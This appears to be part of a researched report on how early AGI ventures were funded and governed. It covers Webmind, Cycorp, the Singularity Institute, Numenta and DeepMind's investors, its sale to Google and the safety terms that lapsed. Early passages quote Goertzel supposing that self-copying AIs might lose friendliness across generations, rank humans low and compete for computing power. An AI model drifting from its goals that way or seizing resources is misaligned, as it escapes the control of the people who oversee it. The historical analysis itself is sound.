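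By January 2001 Goertzel was less reassuring. In messages collected in *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather* (Goertzel, 2001), he predicted that AIs would come to find one another more interesting than people, and might rank friendliness to humans "number 5,347 on their priority list". He also expected them to make altered copies of themselves and compete for computing power. He thought the first AIs able to copy themselves without human help would be friendly, but doubted that their descendants would still be friendly 99 generations later. He added that AIs serving rival commercial interests would inherit the rivalry. He still did not propose stopping, partly because he believed that what he valued most in humanity, such as intelligence and compassion, could flourish in other forms of life.

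Yudkowsky (2001) announced the first draft of his detailed alternative in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* on April 18, sixteen days after Webmind closed. He wanted an AI whose every goal served one top goal, being good to humans, so that it would change itself only in ways that served that goal. He would also have kept it off the internet until it understood what friendliness meant, whereas Goertzel planned to spread his own AI across the internet. The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), opens with praise from Goertzel, who still signed as Webmind's chief technology officer.

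Goertzel admired the work but did not accept its central idea. In an essay on AI morality, he argued that friendliness to humans was too specific a value to stay at the top of an AI's goals, and that a system rewriting itself would soon rearrange them (Goertzel, 2002). In *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002), he also argued that an AI might slightly damage its understanding of friendliness during one rewrite, then use the damaged version to guide the next. He suggested that regular contact with friendly people might prevent this, but did not claim that it would be enough.

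### Did any investor ask about safety?

No investor is on record as having asked Webmind about safety. Goertzel's long account of the fundraising doesn't mention it, and neither does the press release on Siciliano's appointment or the bankruptcy announcement. Goertzel also didn't mention it in the questions and answers he wrote for possible investors in June 2001, although he sent them to the SL4 mailing list, where people had been debating safety with him for months. One of the five questions was about his plans for real AI and the Singularity, the point at which technological change outpaces human understanding. He answered that selling software to biologists would help pay for the work.

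This silence is weak evidence about what investors thought. Private conversations are rarely recorded, and Goertzel was explaining a bankruptcy, so he had little reason to mention a concern that an investor raised in passing. But he described in detail who paid, who withdrew and what he believed their motives were. If an investor had made safety a condition, or had walked away because of it, he would probably have said so. Safety therefore probably did not decide any of the deals, but it is much less certain that nobody raised it. Many of the investors also seem to have doubted that the machine would ever think, in which case they had no reason to ask for safeguards.

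There is also no sign that investors made Webmind less careful. It had made no safety commitments for them to weaken, and Goertzel's plans hardly changed after they left. In April 2001, a few dozen people were still working on the engine unpaid, and he wrote that they might finish it in their spare time and "unleash it upon the Net" without any commercial purpose. His willingness to release it came from beliefs about AI that he had held before anyone funded him.

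The bankruptcy could have mattered more for safety if the technology had worked. Webmind had made no promises about how anyone might use a self-improving AI, so a buyer would have had none to honor. By June 2001 Siciliano and a large firm were preparing to bid for Webmind's intellectual property, and Goertzel expected no rival bidders. Goertzel and about a dozen former colleagues offered the future owners a share of the group's new company in return for permission to keep using the designs. Shane Legg, who had also worked at Webmind, co-founded DeepMind nine years later.

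## Which AGI ventures survived the 2000s, and who paid for them?

After Webmind collapsed in 2001, few investors would fund AGI. The AGI ventures that survived the decade relied mostly on contracts, customers, private fortunes or donations. Comparing them helps separate the effects of venture capital from the effects of simply needing money.

| Venture | Main funders | What it sold | Founder's view of the danger |
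|---|---|---|---|
| Cycorp (1994) | Government agencies, then large companies | Software built on a store of common-sense rules | Machines will make people smarter, not take over |
| Singularity Institute (2000) | Donors | No product | Superhuman AI could be disastrous unless its builders make it friendly |
| Adaptive A.I. (2001) | Private investors and customers | Automated phone service, through SmartAction | Human misuse is a bigger worry than AGI itself |
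| Novamente (2001) | Contract customers | AI consulting and custom software | An AI's friendliness may not survive repeated self-modification |
| Numenta (2005) | Its founders and other private backers | Software that spots anomalies in data | Machines will not have human drives unless people add them |

### Cycorp's contracts

Cycorp had the long-term funding that Goertzel wished he had raised for Webmind. Doug Lenat, a Stanford computer scientist, began its program, Cyc, in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium that American technology leaders set up because they feared Japanese competition. He wanted to give computers common sense by writing it down as rules, such as that people sleep at night, that big things don't fit inside small ones, and that whoever owns a shirt owns its buttons.

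In *AI* (2018), the Computer History Museum's transcript of a meeting of AI pioneers, Lenat recalled that three well-known computer scientists had each estimated that Cyc would need about a million rules. He had expected to finish in less than ten years. By 2018 Cyc had 25 million rules, and his staff were still adding more.

MCC's members and other sponsors put $40 million to $50 million into Cyc over its first decade. When the consortium's funding shrank, Lenat spun the project off as a separate company, Cycorp, and kept about 90% of the shares. Cycorp brought in roughly $150 million over the next 24 years, or about $6 million a year. At first the money came from old sponsors such as Apple and Microsoft. From about 1996 to 2011, most of it came from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and from intelligence agencies. After that, it came from large companies that licensed the software.

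Lenat told the museum he had avoided large investments, debt and a stock-market listing because any of them could have put the whole effort at risk. That is hard to reconcile with Persana, a commercial database, which lists a $10 million equity round in July 2017, ten months before he said this. Even if the round took place, Cycorp had already lasted more than twenty years without one. Wood wrote in *The Cost of Common Sense*, a magazine article from around the company's tenth anniversary, that most venture capitalists would have written off the investment or demanded the chief executive's removal long before then.

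Lenat tried to choose customers whose problems would force his staff to add general knowledge. A job for the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital group, required Cyc to know that pressure builds up behind a pinch in a tube, a rule that would later be useful to an oil company. He described the split between the mission and earning a living as "80/80", meaning that most of the work served both. This was his own estimate, and he had set a lower bar earlier in the same conversation, saying he looked for projects that were at least half in the direction he wanted to go. He also admitted that Cycorp concentrated on healthcare, finance and energy because the money was there.

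A colleague asked Lenat whether Cyc might reach a tipping point once it knew enough. Lenat doubted it. He said that long before then, people working with software would become smarter together, and that this would not amount to machines taking over. He mentioned no safety commitment, and some commitments would have been ruinous. For example, if Cycorp had refused military and intelligence work, it would have lost its main income for about fifteen years.

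In 2018 Lenat thought Cyc would be able to learn largely by reading in less than five years. He died in 2023. Cycorp now offers its software for uses such as hospital operations and supply chains. Its history weakens Goertzel's claim that five years of secure funding would have been enough for Webmind, since Lenat had more than thirty years of fairly steady money and still did not reach his goal.

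### How a call-center business stopped Voss's research

Peter Voss had taken a business software company from a garage to a listing on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange. Leaving the company freed him to study intelligence for several years, and in 2001 he founded Adaptive A.I. to build a program that could learn as people do. His team finished a first version in 2008 and used it in a product that answered customers' phone calls. A new company, SmartAction, sold the product.

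The product worked well enough to sell, but the research suffered. According to Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI*, Voss said that selling it had shifted the company's focus from general AI to specific solutions for customers: "Our AGI research was essentially halted." In Emerj's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*, he explained that programmers can always get good results faster and more cheaply by hand-coding human knowledge than by making a system learn it. A company with customers waiting will therefore keep taking this shortcut, and its AI will become narrower. Webmind's engineers had taken the same shortcut with the Market Predictor.

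Contract work did less harm at Cycorp, probably because Lenat's research itself consisted of writing knowledge in by hand. A rule his staff wrote for a hospital stayed in Cyc permanently, while a similar rule at SmartAction helped one customer but didn't help Voss understand learning. Relying on customers for income therefore did more harm when the paid work differed from the research, as it did for a lab that wanted a machine to learn for itself.

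Voss started another company, AGI Innovations, in 2014, with a thirty-month plan to build the next prototype. By 2026 his account gave investors a larger role. In Boom Room's *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong*, he said that the investors in the call-center business had not shared his aim of human-level AI, "so we sold that company". His next investors also wanted a product on the market soon. About eighteen months before the interview, he paused commercial work to return to research.

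Both accounts can be true, since customers may have halted the research and investors may then have made it hard to restart. The earlier account is closer to the events, but Voss gave it while announcing new funding, when a founder has reason to avoid criticizing investors.

Voss (2006) saw little evidence that an AGI would harm people unless somebody designed it to. He was more afraid of an AGI with no mind of its own, because it would be only as moral as the person using it. He thought it would matter a great deal whether his company or the military built the first AGI, and he expected legal limits to be largely ineffective. He said his company had a core group of advisers trying to think ahead and guide the technology, but he did not say that they could overrule anyone.

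### Numenta's patient money

Jeff Hawkins had made a fortune from the Palm handheld computer and could fund long-term research himself. In 2005 he founded Numenta with Donna Dubinsky, who had run Palm, and the engineer Dileep George. They wanted to work out how the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, produces intelligence, and to write software on the same principles. The founders and other private backers provided most of the money. Numenta tried to sell products, including a tool that spotted unusual behavior in computer servers, but brain research remained its main work into the 2020s. George left in 2010 to co-found Vicarious.

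Numenta fits the prediction that patient funding protects long-term research, but that funding did not lead to safety commitments because Hawkins saw little need for them. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argued that a machine modelled on the neocortex would not inherit the drives of older parts of the brain, such as the urge to survive or dominate, and so would not turn on people on its own.

### Goertzel's appeal for donations

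Goertzel had no fortune, and in the summer of 2001 he asked for both donations and investment. He and former Webmind colleagues had set up a nonprofit, the Real AI Institute, which sought $500,000 by the end of August. The money would cover a year's living expenses for two scientists in the United States and twelve engineers and scientists in Brazil. They expected to put a "baby" digital mind on their website by the end of March 2002, where anyone could talk to it.

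They argued for a nonprofit because they believed no company should own real AI, and because they could bring it to everyone instead of serving one firm's shareholders. OpenAI's founders made a similar argument in 2015. But the institute's appeal did not mention the risk of building such a mind or of releasing it among internet users.

Goertzel already expected the appeal to struggle. In June, he pitched Cognitive Bioscience, the biology software company he was starting, to the SL4 mailing list, whose readers included people he had just met at a futurist conference. He wrote that, judging from his first inquiries, the company would be "much easier to fund" than pure research, so he was putting his effort there. If even these readers preferred shares in a biotech firm, pure AGI research had very few likely donors.

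The two requests also promised different things. Donors were told their money would feed fourteen people for a year. Investors who put in $1 million were told to expect profitability within about twelve months and revenue of $20 million to $80 million in 2003, though the company did not yet have a product.

Neither plan worked out as written. Goertzel carried on with his design at Novamente, which supported itself by consulting and writing AI software for companies and government agencies. He kept thinking about how an AI's goals might change as it rewrote itself, but Novamente's customers were not paying for that. In 2008 the company donated a large body of code, developed over about seven years, to OpenCog, a new open-source project. The Singularity Institute partly funded OpenCog, even though Yudkowsky disagreed with Goertzel over safety.

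### Did donors turn the Singularity Institute towards safety?

Yudkowsky founded the institute in July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. They meant to build the AI themselves. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (the institute took that name in 2013), the mission in its early tax filings was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute's own later history, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, describes the original goal more bluntly as speeding up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. According to that history, Yudkowsky realized between 2000 and 2003 that such an AI would not automatically share human values, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem.

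Donors are unlikely to have caused this change. The institute began accepting donations on April 8, 2001, after it received tax-exempt status. Yudkowsky released the draft of *Creating Friendly AI* ten days later, so he must have done most of the work beforehand. In the Foresight Institute's announcement that donations were open, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, he already listed "goal architectures for benevolence" among the subjects the institute was studying, and said it was starting to promote them to other AI projects.

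The Singularity Institute's early donors were mostly transhumanists and futurists, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of an encyclopedia entry. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, arrived much later. From December 2005 to February 2006, he matched other people's gifts up to $100,000. By then the institute had been working on friendliness for about five years, and it doesn't seem to have changed course to attract his money.

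Lack of money may have influenced the institute more than donors' wishes did. In July 2001 the institute started work on Flare, a programming language for writing self-improving AI, but canceled the project in 2003. The encyclopedia entry attributes the cancellation to the growing focus on friendliness. But in April 2003 Yudkowsky was also telling supporters that the institute still needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". A charity that cannot hire a programming team can still support one person writing theory, so a lack of money would have pushed the institute away from building an AI whatever its founders believed.

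Donor funding did not keep the institute strictly to safety either. The institute made Goertzel its director of research in 2007 and gave OpenCog a grant the following year. A commenter in the online discussion *Advice for AI makers* could not understand why an organization that wanted to persuade people not to build AGI had appointed a man who was helping to build one. Goertzel accepted that AGI carried risks, but wrote that he had never seen a clear argument for what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that an advanced AGI without a provably friendly design would probably bring disaster. He stepped down in 2010, after the executive director had left and the institute had lost interest in OpenCog. Timelines does not list a donor's complaint as the reason.

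Donors may have had more influence after that. Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, co-sponsored a $125,000 matching campaign that ended in January 2011. In an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), he put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits" and said he would rather the institute develop tools against the danger than raise awareness of it. GiveWell declined to recommend the institute in 2012, and in 2013 the institute cut back its public outreach in favor of mathematical research on friendly AI. The shift matched Tallinn's preference, but the institute's new leadership may have wanted it too.

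The institute has since relied on a few large donors. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* names twelve who have each given at least $500,000, including Tallinn, Thiel's foundation and several cryptocurrency investors. Their support allowed it to work for decades without a product, and later to keep much of its research secret. The institute never built an AI, and its largest effect on AGI companies may have come through its contacts, since it helped DeepMind's founders reach Thiel.

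### Founders' beliefs and missing ventures

Concern about safety at these ventures depended more on the founder's beliefs than on the source of the money. Voss had safety advisers at a commercial company, while the Real AI Institute asked for donations without mentioning safety. Hawkins had the most freedom of all and saw no serious problem. Funding had more influence on whether anyone could make safety their job. Yudkowsky could at the Singularity Institute because donors would pay for that work, whereas customers of Cycorp, SmartAction and Novamente had no reason to pay for it.

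These companies also show that a company can set aside a long-term goal even without a venture fund's deadline. Serving SmartAction's phone customers was enough to stop Voss's research, so investors are not necessarily to blame when research or safety work shrinks at a venture-backed lab.

These five ventures are a small and biased sample, because their founders stayed in the field and kept giving interviews, often while raising money for something else. Other companies disappeared in the same crash as Webmind, including Artificial Life, which Goertzel called "a really interesting company" in June 2001 as it was going under. Founders who never raised any money left even fewer records, and some of them may have made safety promises that put funders off. The sample therefore probably makes contract work look like a safer way to pay for AGI research than it was, and it can't be used to estimate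 how often caution kept founders from raising the money to start.

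## What did DeepMind's first investors want, and why was it sold?

DeepMind started in London in 2010 with the aim of building AGI, and it found its first large investor through people connected to the Singularity Institute. Its founders were Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience; Shane Legg, who had worked at Webmind; and Mustafa Suleyman, a friend from Hassabis's schooldays. They had no product, and few investors were interested in AI at the time. Hassabis decided to approach Peter Thiel, who had a venture capital firm called Founders Fund and also paid for the Singularity Summit, a conference on superhuman AI.

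Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the summit because he wanted one minute with Thiel, according to Hodson in *DeepMind and Google*. His talk, in August 2010, was about building AGI from what neuroscience had learned about how the brain processes information. According to Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) in *Ego, fear and money*, Yudkowsky introduced the two men, and Hassabis counted on Thiel's love of chess to start a conversation. Thiel and his firm agreed to invest £1.4 million, or about $2.25 million. Hodson puts the whole round at £2 million.

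Thiel wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley because he doubted that anyone could build a big technology company elsewhere. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* quotes a talk in which Hassabis recalled eventually persuading him that there were good reasons to stay in London. So DeepMind could refuse its main backer something he cared about, even though it had no revenue.

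### Why they invested

In a talk at the 2009 summit, Thiel said his biggest fear was not a robot uprising but that the Singularity would take too long to arrive. He thought the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. He wasn't talking about DeepMind, but he said this a year before investing in it, so the remark wasn't shaped by hindsight. *Book review*, a post on the online forum LessWrong about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, says Thiel was also comfortable with the company partly because it was such a contrarian bet. Neither reason for investing would have led him to ask for caution, although he had given money to the Singularity Institute and presumably knew the arguments for caution.

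Jaan Tallinn, the Skype developer who also gave to the institute, was worried about AI before he put money into it. He said in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Pausing the AI Revolution?* that he had invested in AI research companies "not to make money, but to have some kind of influence". He approached Hassabis at a conference, and they became friends. By his own account, his fund invested in DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

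Tallinn deliberately kept his stakes small. He said on the Manifold podcast that he wanted a voice in AI companies and wanted to displace investors who did not care about the danger, without speeding the companies up. He told founders that because he was investing his own money, he could give up profits more easily than a VC could. He would not, for instance, push them to take a defense contract.

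Tallinn gave these explanations more than a decade after he invested, when he was campaigning publicly for AI labs to slow down. But his 2011 interview with GiveWell shows he was already worried about AI, and he joined DeepMind's board that December. So his stated motive is about as well supported as any in this history.

Elon Musk met Hassabis about two years after Thiel's investment, at a conference that Thiel's fund organized. Over lunch at SpaceX, Musk said he wanted to colonize Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Metz and colleagues write that Musk had not thought of this, and that he soon invested to be closer to the technology's creation. Musk has also said he invested partly to keep watch on something dangerous.

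His later attempt to buy DeepMind himself fits that explanation, but it fits a wish for control just as well. According to *Book review*, he made the attempt supposedly to safeguard DeepMind for humanity, and Mallaby portrays him as bitter when Hassabis turned him down.

MrWeb, a trade news site, also lists Horizons Ventures among the investors. Its motives are less clear.

### How much say the investors had

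Pulse took the main shareholdings at the time of the sale from a document on the UK company register. The last two columns show what each holding would have been worth at the lowest and highest reported sale prices, without accounting for share options or any shareholder's right to be paid first.

| Shareholder | Share of the company | At $400 million | At $650 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 27.4% | $109 million | $178 million |
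| Demis Hassabis | 20.9% | $84 million | $136 million |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 5.3% | $21 million | $34 million |
| Shane Legg | 4.5% | $18 million | $29 million |
| Elon Musk | 3.1% | $12 million | $20 million |

Founders Fund owned more of DeepMind than any one of its three founders, but less than the 30.7% they held together. Pulse states that it owned more than all three founders, which is true only if they are counted separately. If every share carried one vote, neither Founders Fund nor the founders together could have controlled a shareholder vote alone. Founders Fund could still have blocked changes to the company's articles, its internal rulebook, because UK law requires 75% of the votes to change them.

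DeepMind's founders did not always hold a majority of the board seats, according to the list of directors at Companies House, the UK company register, although a DeepMind spokesperson told the press that they had always had a board majority. For most of 2011, Hassabis was the only founder among the three directors, alongside Luke Nosek of Founders Fund and David Gammon. On December 23, 2011, Gammon left and Legg, Suleyman and Tallinn joined, giving the founders three of the five seats. After Bart Swanson, an executive, joined in June 2013, they had three of six. The founders may have had extra votes that the list would not show.

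Tallinn probably got his board seat as part of an investment. DeepMind reported his appointment to Companies House on the same day as new articles of association and an issue of shares, and SCAI's short biography *Jaan Tallinn* calls him a former "investor director". A director can see a company's finances and plans, question its managers and vote on major decisions. But UK directors must promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole, so Tallinn could not act purely as a representative of AI safety. He had one of five votes, and later one of six, so he could not block a decision by himself unless the articles gave him a veto.

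How he used the seat is not documented, but one remark suggests that it did not lead DeepMind to set up a safety team early on. In Palladium's *We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power* (2019), he praised DeepMind's safety researchers but said that the company "tacked this capability on later", whereas OpenAI had cared about safety from the start.

Musk held about three times as many shares as Tallinn's fund but never had a board seat. Both men lost their position when Google bought DeepMind, and Tallinn left the board on the day of the sale, January 24, 2014. Buying shares is an unreliable way to oversee a dangerous technology, because the other shareholders can sell the company to a buyer who doesn't want oversight. By 2023 Tallinn thought his strategy had failed across the industry. "Plan A failed," he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest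 startups* (2023). He complained that people at AI labs worried in private but avoided acting on their worries in public.

### Why Hassabis sold

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent. Metz and colleagues write that he considered this the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. His promise of independence was therefore also a safety commitment. DeepMind remained independent for a little over three years.

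The price of talent had a lot to do with the sale. In late 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and two of his students put themselves up for auction after building a program that was unusually good at recognizing objects in photographs. DeepMind joined the bidding but soon dropped out. Google won the three researchers for $44 million, nearly fourteen times what DeepMind had raised in its entire first round. Hassabis concluded that he had no choice but to sell DeepMind.

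At about the same time, Thiel stopped investing. *Book review* reports that he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. A venture investor would be expected to reason this way, since a higher share price lowers his potential return, and nothing suggests that safety influenced the decision. But DeepMind could no longer count on its largest shareholder for more funding just as its costs were rising.

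Hodson writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched out a plan to pay for research by designing games. Companies House records new share issues in March, April, June and December 2013, so other people were probably still willing to invest. The trouble was that Hassabis, according to *Book Review*, a Substack post about Mallaby's book, was spending half his time looking for funding in California and hated it. He also expected to need far more computing power, and the LessWrong review says he chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise him enough.

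The investor pressure here seems to have been indirect. No investor in these accounts asks for a sale. Hassabis considered what the next several years of fundraising would involve and decided he would rather do science. A patient funder with enough money might have changed his mind, but he would still have had to compete with Google for researchers. The LessWrong review points out that OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough while staying independent, although it was hard. Their independence is limited, however, because part of that money was billions from cloud companies.

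The investors had little reason to object to the sale. Hodson reports that Thiel and other early backers earned a 5,000% return, about fifty times their money, in little more than three years, far above a venture fund's usual target.

Musk may even have hastened the sale. Both reviews of Mallaby's book say that Musk drew Google's attention to DeepMind by boasting about his stake to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Metz and colleagues instead credit a demonstration of DeepMind's software playing old Atari games. MrWeb cites a *Forbes* report that Google had already tried and failed to buy DeepMind in 2012.

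### What the founders got Google to promise

By the end of 2012, both Google and Facebook wanted to buy DeepMind. Metz and colleagues report that the founders set two conditions for a sale: nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI technology. Some accounts say the ban also covered surveillance. According to the LessWrong review, Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for the board.

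DeepMind's founders could insist on safety terms as well as money because they had enough cash that they didn't have to sell yet, and two rich bidders wanted the same scarce researchers. Webmind had been nearly broke and in no position to bargain.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, offered the founders a bigger payout but would not accept the conditions, and they turned him down. People who were only pretending to care about safety would probably have taken the money. But the founders had other reasons to prefer Google. Hassabis got the impression from talking to Zuckerberg that Zuckerberg didn't see AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing, and Google had the computers. It is also unclear whether the other shareholders gave anything up, because Metz and colleagues describe a larger payout to the founders, while the LessWrong review says only that Facebook offered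 more for the company.

Reports of what Google paid differ. MrWeb gives $400 million to $500 million, Hodson gives $600 million, and Metz and colleagues give $650 million. Knowles (2026), in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of Mallaby's book, also gives $650 million and says that Hassabis made $136 million. His 20.9% share of $650 million would be almost exactly that amount, which supports the $650 million price unless someone calculated his payout from it.

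Much less is known about the legal force of the safety terms. Hodson revealed in 2019 that the two companies had signed a contract drafted by senior London barristers, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, in the year before the sale. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the company might create it. One anonymous source, described as familiar with the deal, told Hodson that this gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of the technology. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement.

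Even if the source was right, the agreement had weak points. It covered only AGI, so Google could have argued that a powerful and profitable system fell outside it. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board, which gave them a say but made the board less independent than the one they had asked for.

Enforcement was probably the biggest problem. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman all resigned as directors of DeepMind's UK company on the day of the sale, and the new directors included a lawyer who gave Google's headquarters as his address. If Google and DeepMind were the only parties to the agreement, then Google had chosen the people with the authority to sue it over a breach. The founders could have avoided this by signing as individuals with their own right to sue, but Hodson does not say whether they did. If they didn't, they had to rely on Google's goodwill and its fear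 of losing them and their staff.

### Vicarious

Vicarious, which Dileep George co-founded in 2010, raised money from some of the same people. Tallinn told The Cognitive Revolution that he had invested in Vicarious and DeepMind at around the same time. Vicarious tried to protect its aims through its legal form, reportedly by registering as a flexible purpose corporation. This form allowed directors to pursue a purpose written into the company's charter even when doing so reduced shareholders' profits. California introduced it in 2012, so Vicarious must have adopted it after its founding.

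Vicarious's special charter could have protected a cautious board from a lawsuit by its investors, but it could not make a board cautious or give the company more time or money. Vicarious moved from general research to robots for factories and warehouses, much as Voss's company had moved to answering phone calls. Alphabet's robotics company, Intrinsic, bought Vicarious in 2022, and some Vicarious researchers joined DeepMind. A special charter does not bind a buyer who takes over the staff and technology. Founders who want their promises to outlast a sale therefore need a contract with the buyer, as DeepMind's founders had, and someone outside the buyer's control who can enforce it.

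## Did Google keep the safety terms it accepted when it bought DeepMind?

Neither of the two conditions DeepMind's founders set for the sale lasted. The independent board meant to oversee AGI held one known meeting, in 2015. The founders then tried for about four years to replace it with something stronger, and failed. The ban on military use lasted longer, but in 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use the models DeepMind builds.

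### One meeting at SpaceX

The board met at SpaceX on August 14, 2015. According to Metz and colleagues, DeepMind's founders met with Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and its chairman, Eric Schmidt. The outsiders included Musk, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival.

Suleyman warned the meeting that AI would spread disinformation and put people out of work, and that Google would have to share its wealth with those who lost their jobs. Musk agreed with him. Schmidt thought the worries were overblown, and Page expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed. Nobody reported any decision about AGI.

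The following January, Hassabis told reporters that the board was "progressing very well". Metz and colleagues write that it never met a second time. DeepMind would not say who belonged to it or what it discussed, so outsiders could not tell that it had stopped meeting.

The choice of members was probably a large part of the problem. Four months after the meeting, Musk and Hoffman were among the backers of OpenAI, and Google could hardly show DeepMind's plans to people funding a competitor. In 2016, Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". People who know enough about AGI to oversee it, and are worried enough to want to, may prefer to build it themselves.

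The board also had little to do, because its contract covered only AGI and in 2015 DeepMind had not built any.

### Project Mario

In 2015 Google reorganized itself under a holding company, Alphabet, and Hassabis saw a chance to make DeepMind a separate company within the group, as Google's self-driving car unit, Waymo, soon became. Alphabet executives, including the finance chief, Ruth Porat, opposed the idea. They argued that AI was too important to the group's strategy for DeepMind to be separated, and that DeepMind, unlike Waymo, had only one customer, Google.

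*The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) follows Project Mario, the four-year negotiation over DeepMind's governance. The founders proposed a board of nine: three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If each member had one vote, neither side could win without at least two of the independents. Alphabet could therefore have lost a vote on what DeepMind did while still paying for it. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected that AI was central to Google's products.

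At a retreat in Scotland in 2017, DeepMind's leaders told staff that they planned to break away from Google. Mallaby reports that the leaders planned to raise $5 billion in outside funding and that Hoffman offered $1 billion towards it.

The $5 billion would have covered more than seven years of losses at DeepMind's 2019 level of £477 million, or about $660 million. But independence would have cost more than covering those losses, because DeepMind's only income came from other Alphabet companies and it relied on Google's computers. Alphabet was also DeepMind's sole shareholder, so the founders could not take the company with them without Alphabet's consent. Without that consent, they could only resign and hope that their staff followed.

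Hodson thought the loyalty of the founders' staff still gave Hassabis considerable power over Google, which did not want those researchers to end up at Facebook or Apple. According to Metz and colleagues, Google responded to the attempted breakaway by raising the pay and share awards of the founders and their staff. A source also told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed back by two years the date on which the founders could leave with everything they had earned from the sale.

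In 2018 the negotiators got as far as a term sheet, a document that sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers draft the full contract. It provided for $15 billion over ten years. The average of $1.5 billion a year was more than twice DeepMind's 2019 loss, and the ten-year term was twice the five years of funding that Goertzel had wished for at Webmind. If Alphabet had signed a contract on those terms, DeepMind would have had both long-term funding and a degree of independence, a combination no other AGI company had achieved.

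The deal collapsed in April 2021, when DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a Verge article about Parmy Olson's reporting in the *Wall Street Journal*. The founders had suggested, among other things, a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single corporation should control such powerful AI. OpenAI's leaders were arguing over their own structure in some of the same years, but they were moving towards investors, while DeepMind's founders wanted more independence from Google.

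After the talks ended, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, made up mostly of senior Google executives, took over ethical oversight of DeepMind's work. A DeepMind spokesperson said that the company had explored different structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support". DeepMind did have autonomy over its research, but its founders had been asking for control over what Google could do with the results.

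Hassabis gave Mallaby more than thirty hours of interviews, according to the publisher, Penguin Random House, so DeepMind's motives in its talks with Google are probably better documented than Google's.

### Why Google refused

Google had ordinary commercial reasons to refuse. Hodson reported that in 2017 DeepMind spent £200 million on staff, billed other Alphabet companies £54 million and lost £282 million. Google told DeepMind that independence made no sense after Google had invested so much money in it. If Google was going to use AI in search, advertising and its other products, a board that could withhold DeepMind's work could also delay those products. Alphabet's directors would also have had to explain to shareholders why they were spending $15 billion on a company they no longer fully controlled.

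Google also distrusted the incentives of independent directors. An outside director can build a reputation by publicly opposing a company, and loses nothing if the company earns less as a result. Two experiments with outside oversight had increased this distrust.

The first was at DeepMind Health, a division that Suleyman led. Its main product was Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to patients with signs of kidney injury. In 2016 the division appointed nine unpaid outsiders to review its work. The reviewers signed no confidentiality agreements and could commission outside experts at the company's expense, according to their second annual report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018). DeepMind Health asked only that they publish a report each year.

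After the panel recommended that DeepMind Health publish its future contracts with public hospitals, the company put the next two on its website. The panel also commissioned a security review that found minor weaknesses, and the company fixed some of them and scheduled work on the rest. But in June 2018 the panel raised a larger concern about how far DeepMind Health could protect itself if Alphabet ordered it to break a promise, and how much a new chief executive could change. It recommended that the company look for ways to make its public commitments hold even if its leaders or owners changed their minds.

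King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, welcomed the panel's "robust challenges". Five months later Google announced its own health division, and within days it emerged that the division would absorb DeepMind Health. The partner hospitals got three days' notice. The panel, whose members had asked whether DeepMind's owner could end the arrangement, was also disbanded.

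Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked with Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind told Hodson that the contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent, and that Google could not use the data for its other products. So DeepMind could argue that it had kept the promise in substance, although Streams was becoming a Google service.

The panel's history hardly supports Google's distrust. Its members had criticized the company in public, as Google might have feared, but what they warned about then happened. One of them, Mike Bracken, had quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than oversight. Several people told Hodson that Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and that Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind said it did not recall this, and the panel's chair, Julian Huppert, argued that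 the freedom to speak openly made the panel more radical than Bracken acknowledged. If Hodson's sources are right, Suleyman refused to give outsiders the same power over his own division that he wanted them to have over Google.

Google set up the second body itself. Walker (2019) announced its eight members on March 26, 2019, in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. They would meet four times that year to advise Google on difficult uses of AI such as facial recognition. The members included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Within a week, almost a thousand Google employees, academics and others had signed a letter objecting to the council's membership, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). Google dissolved the council on April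 4, before it had done any work.

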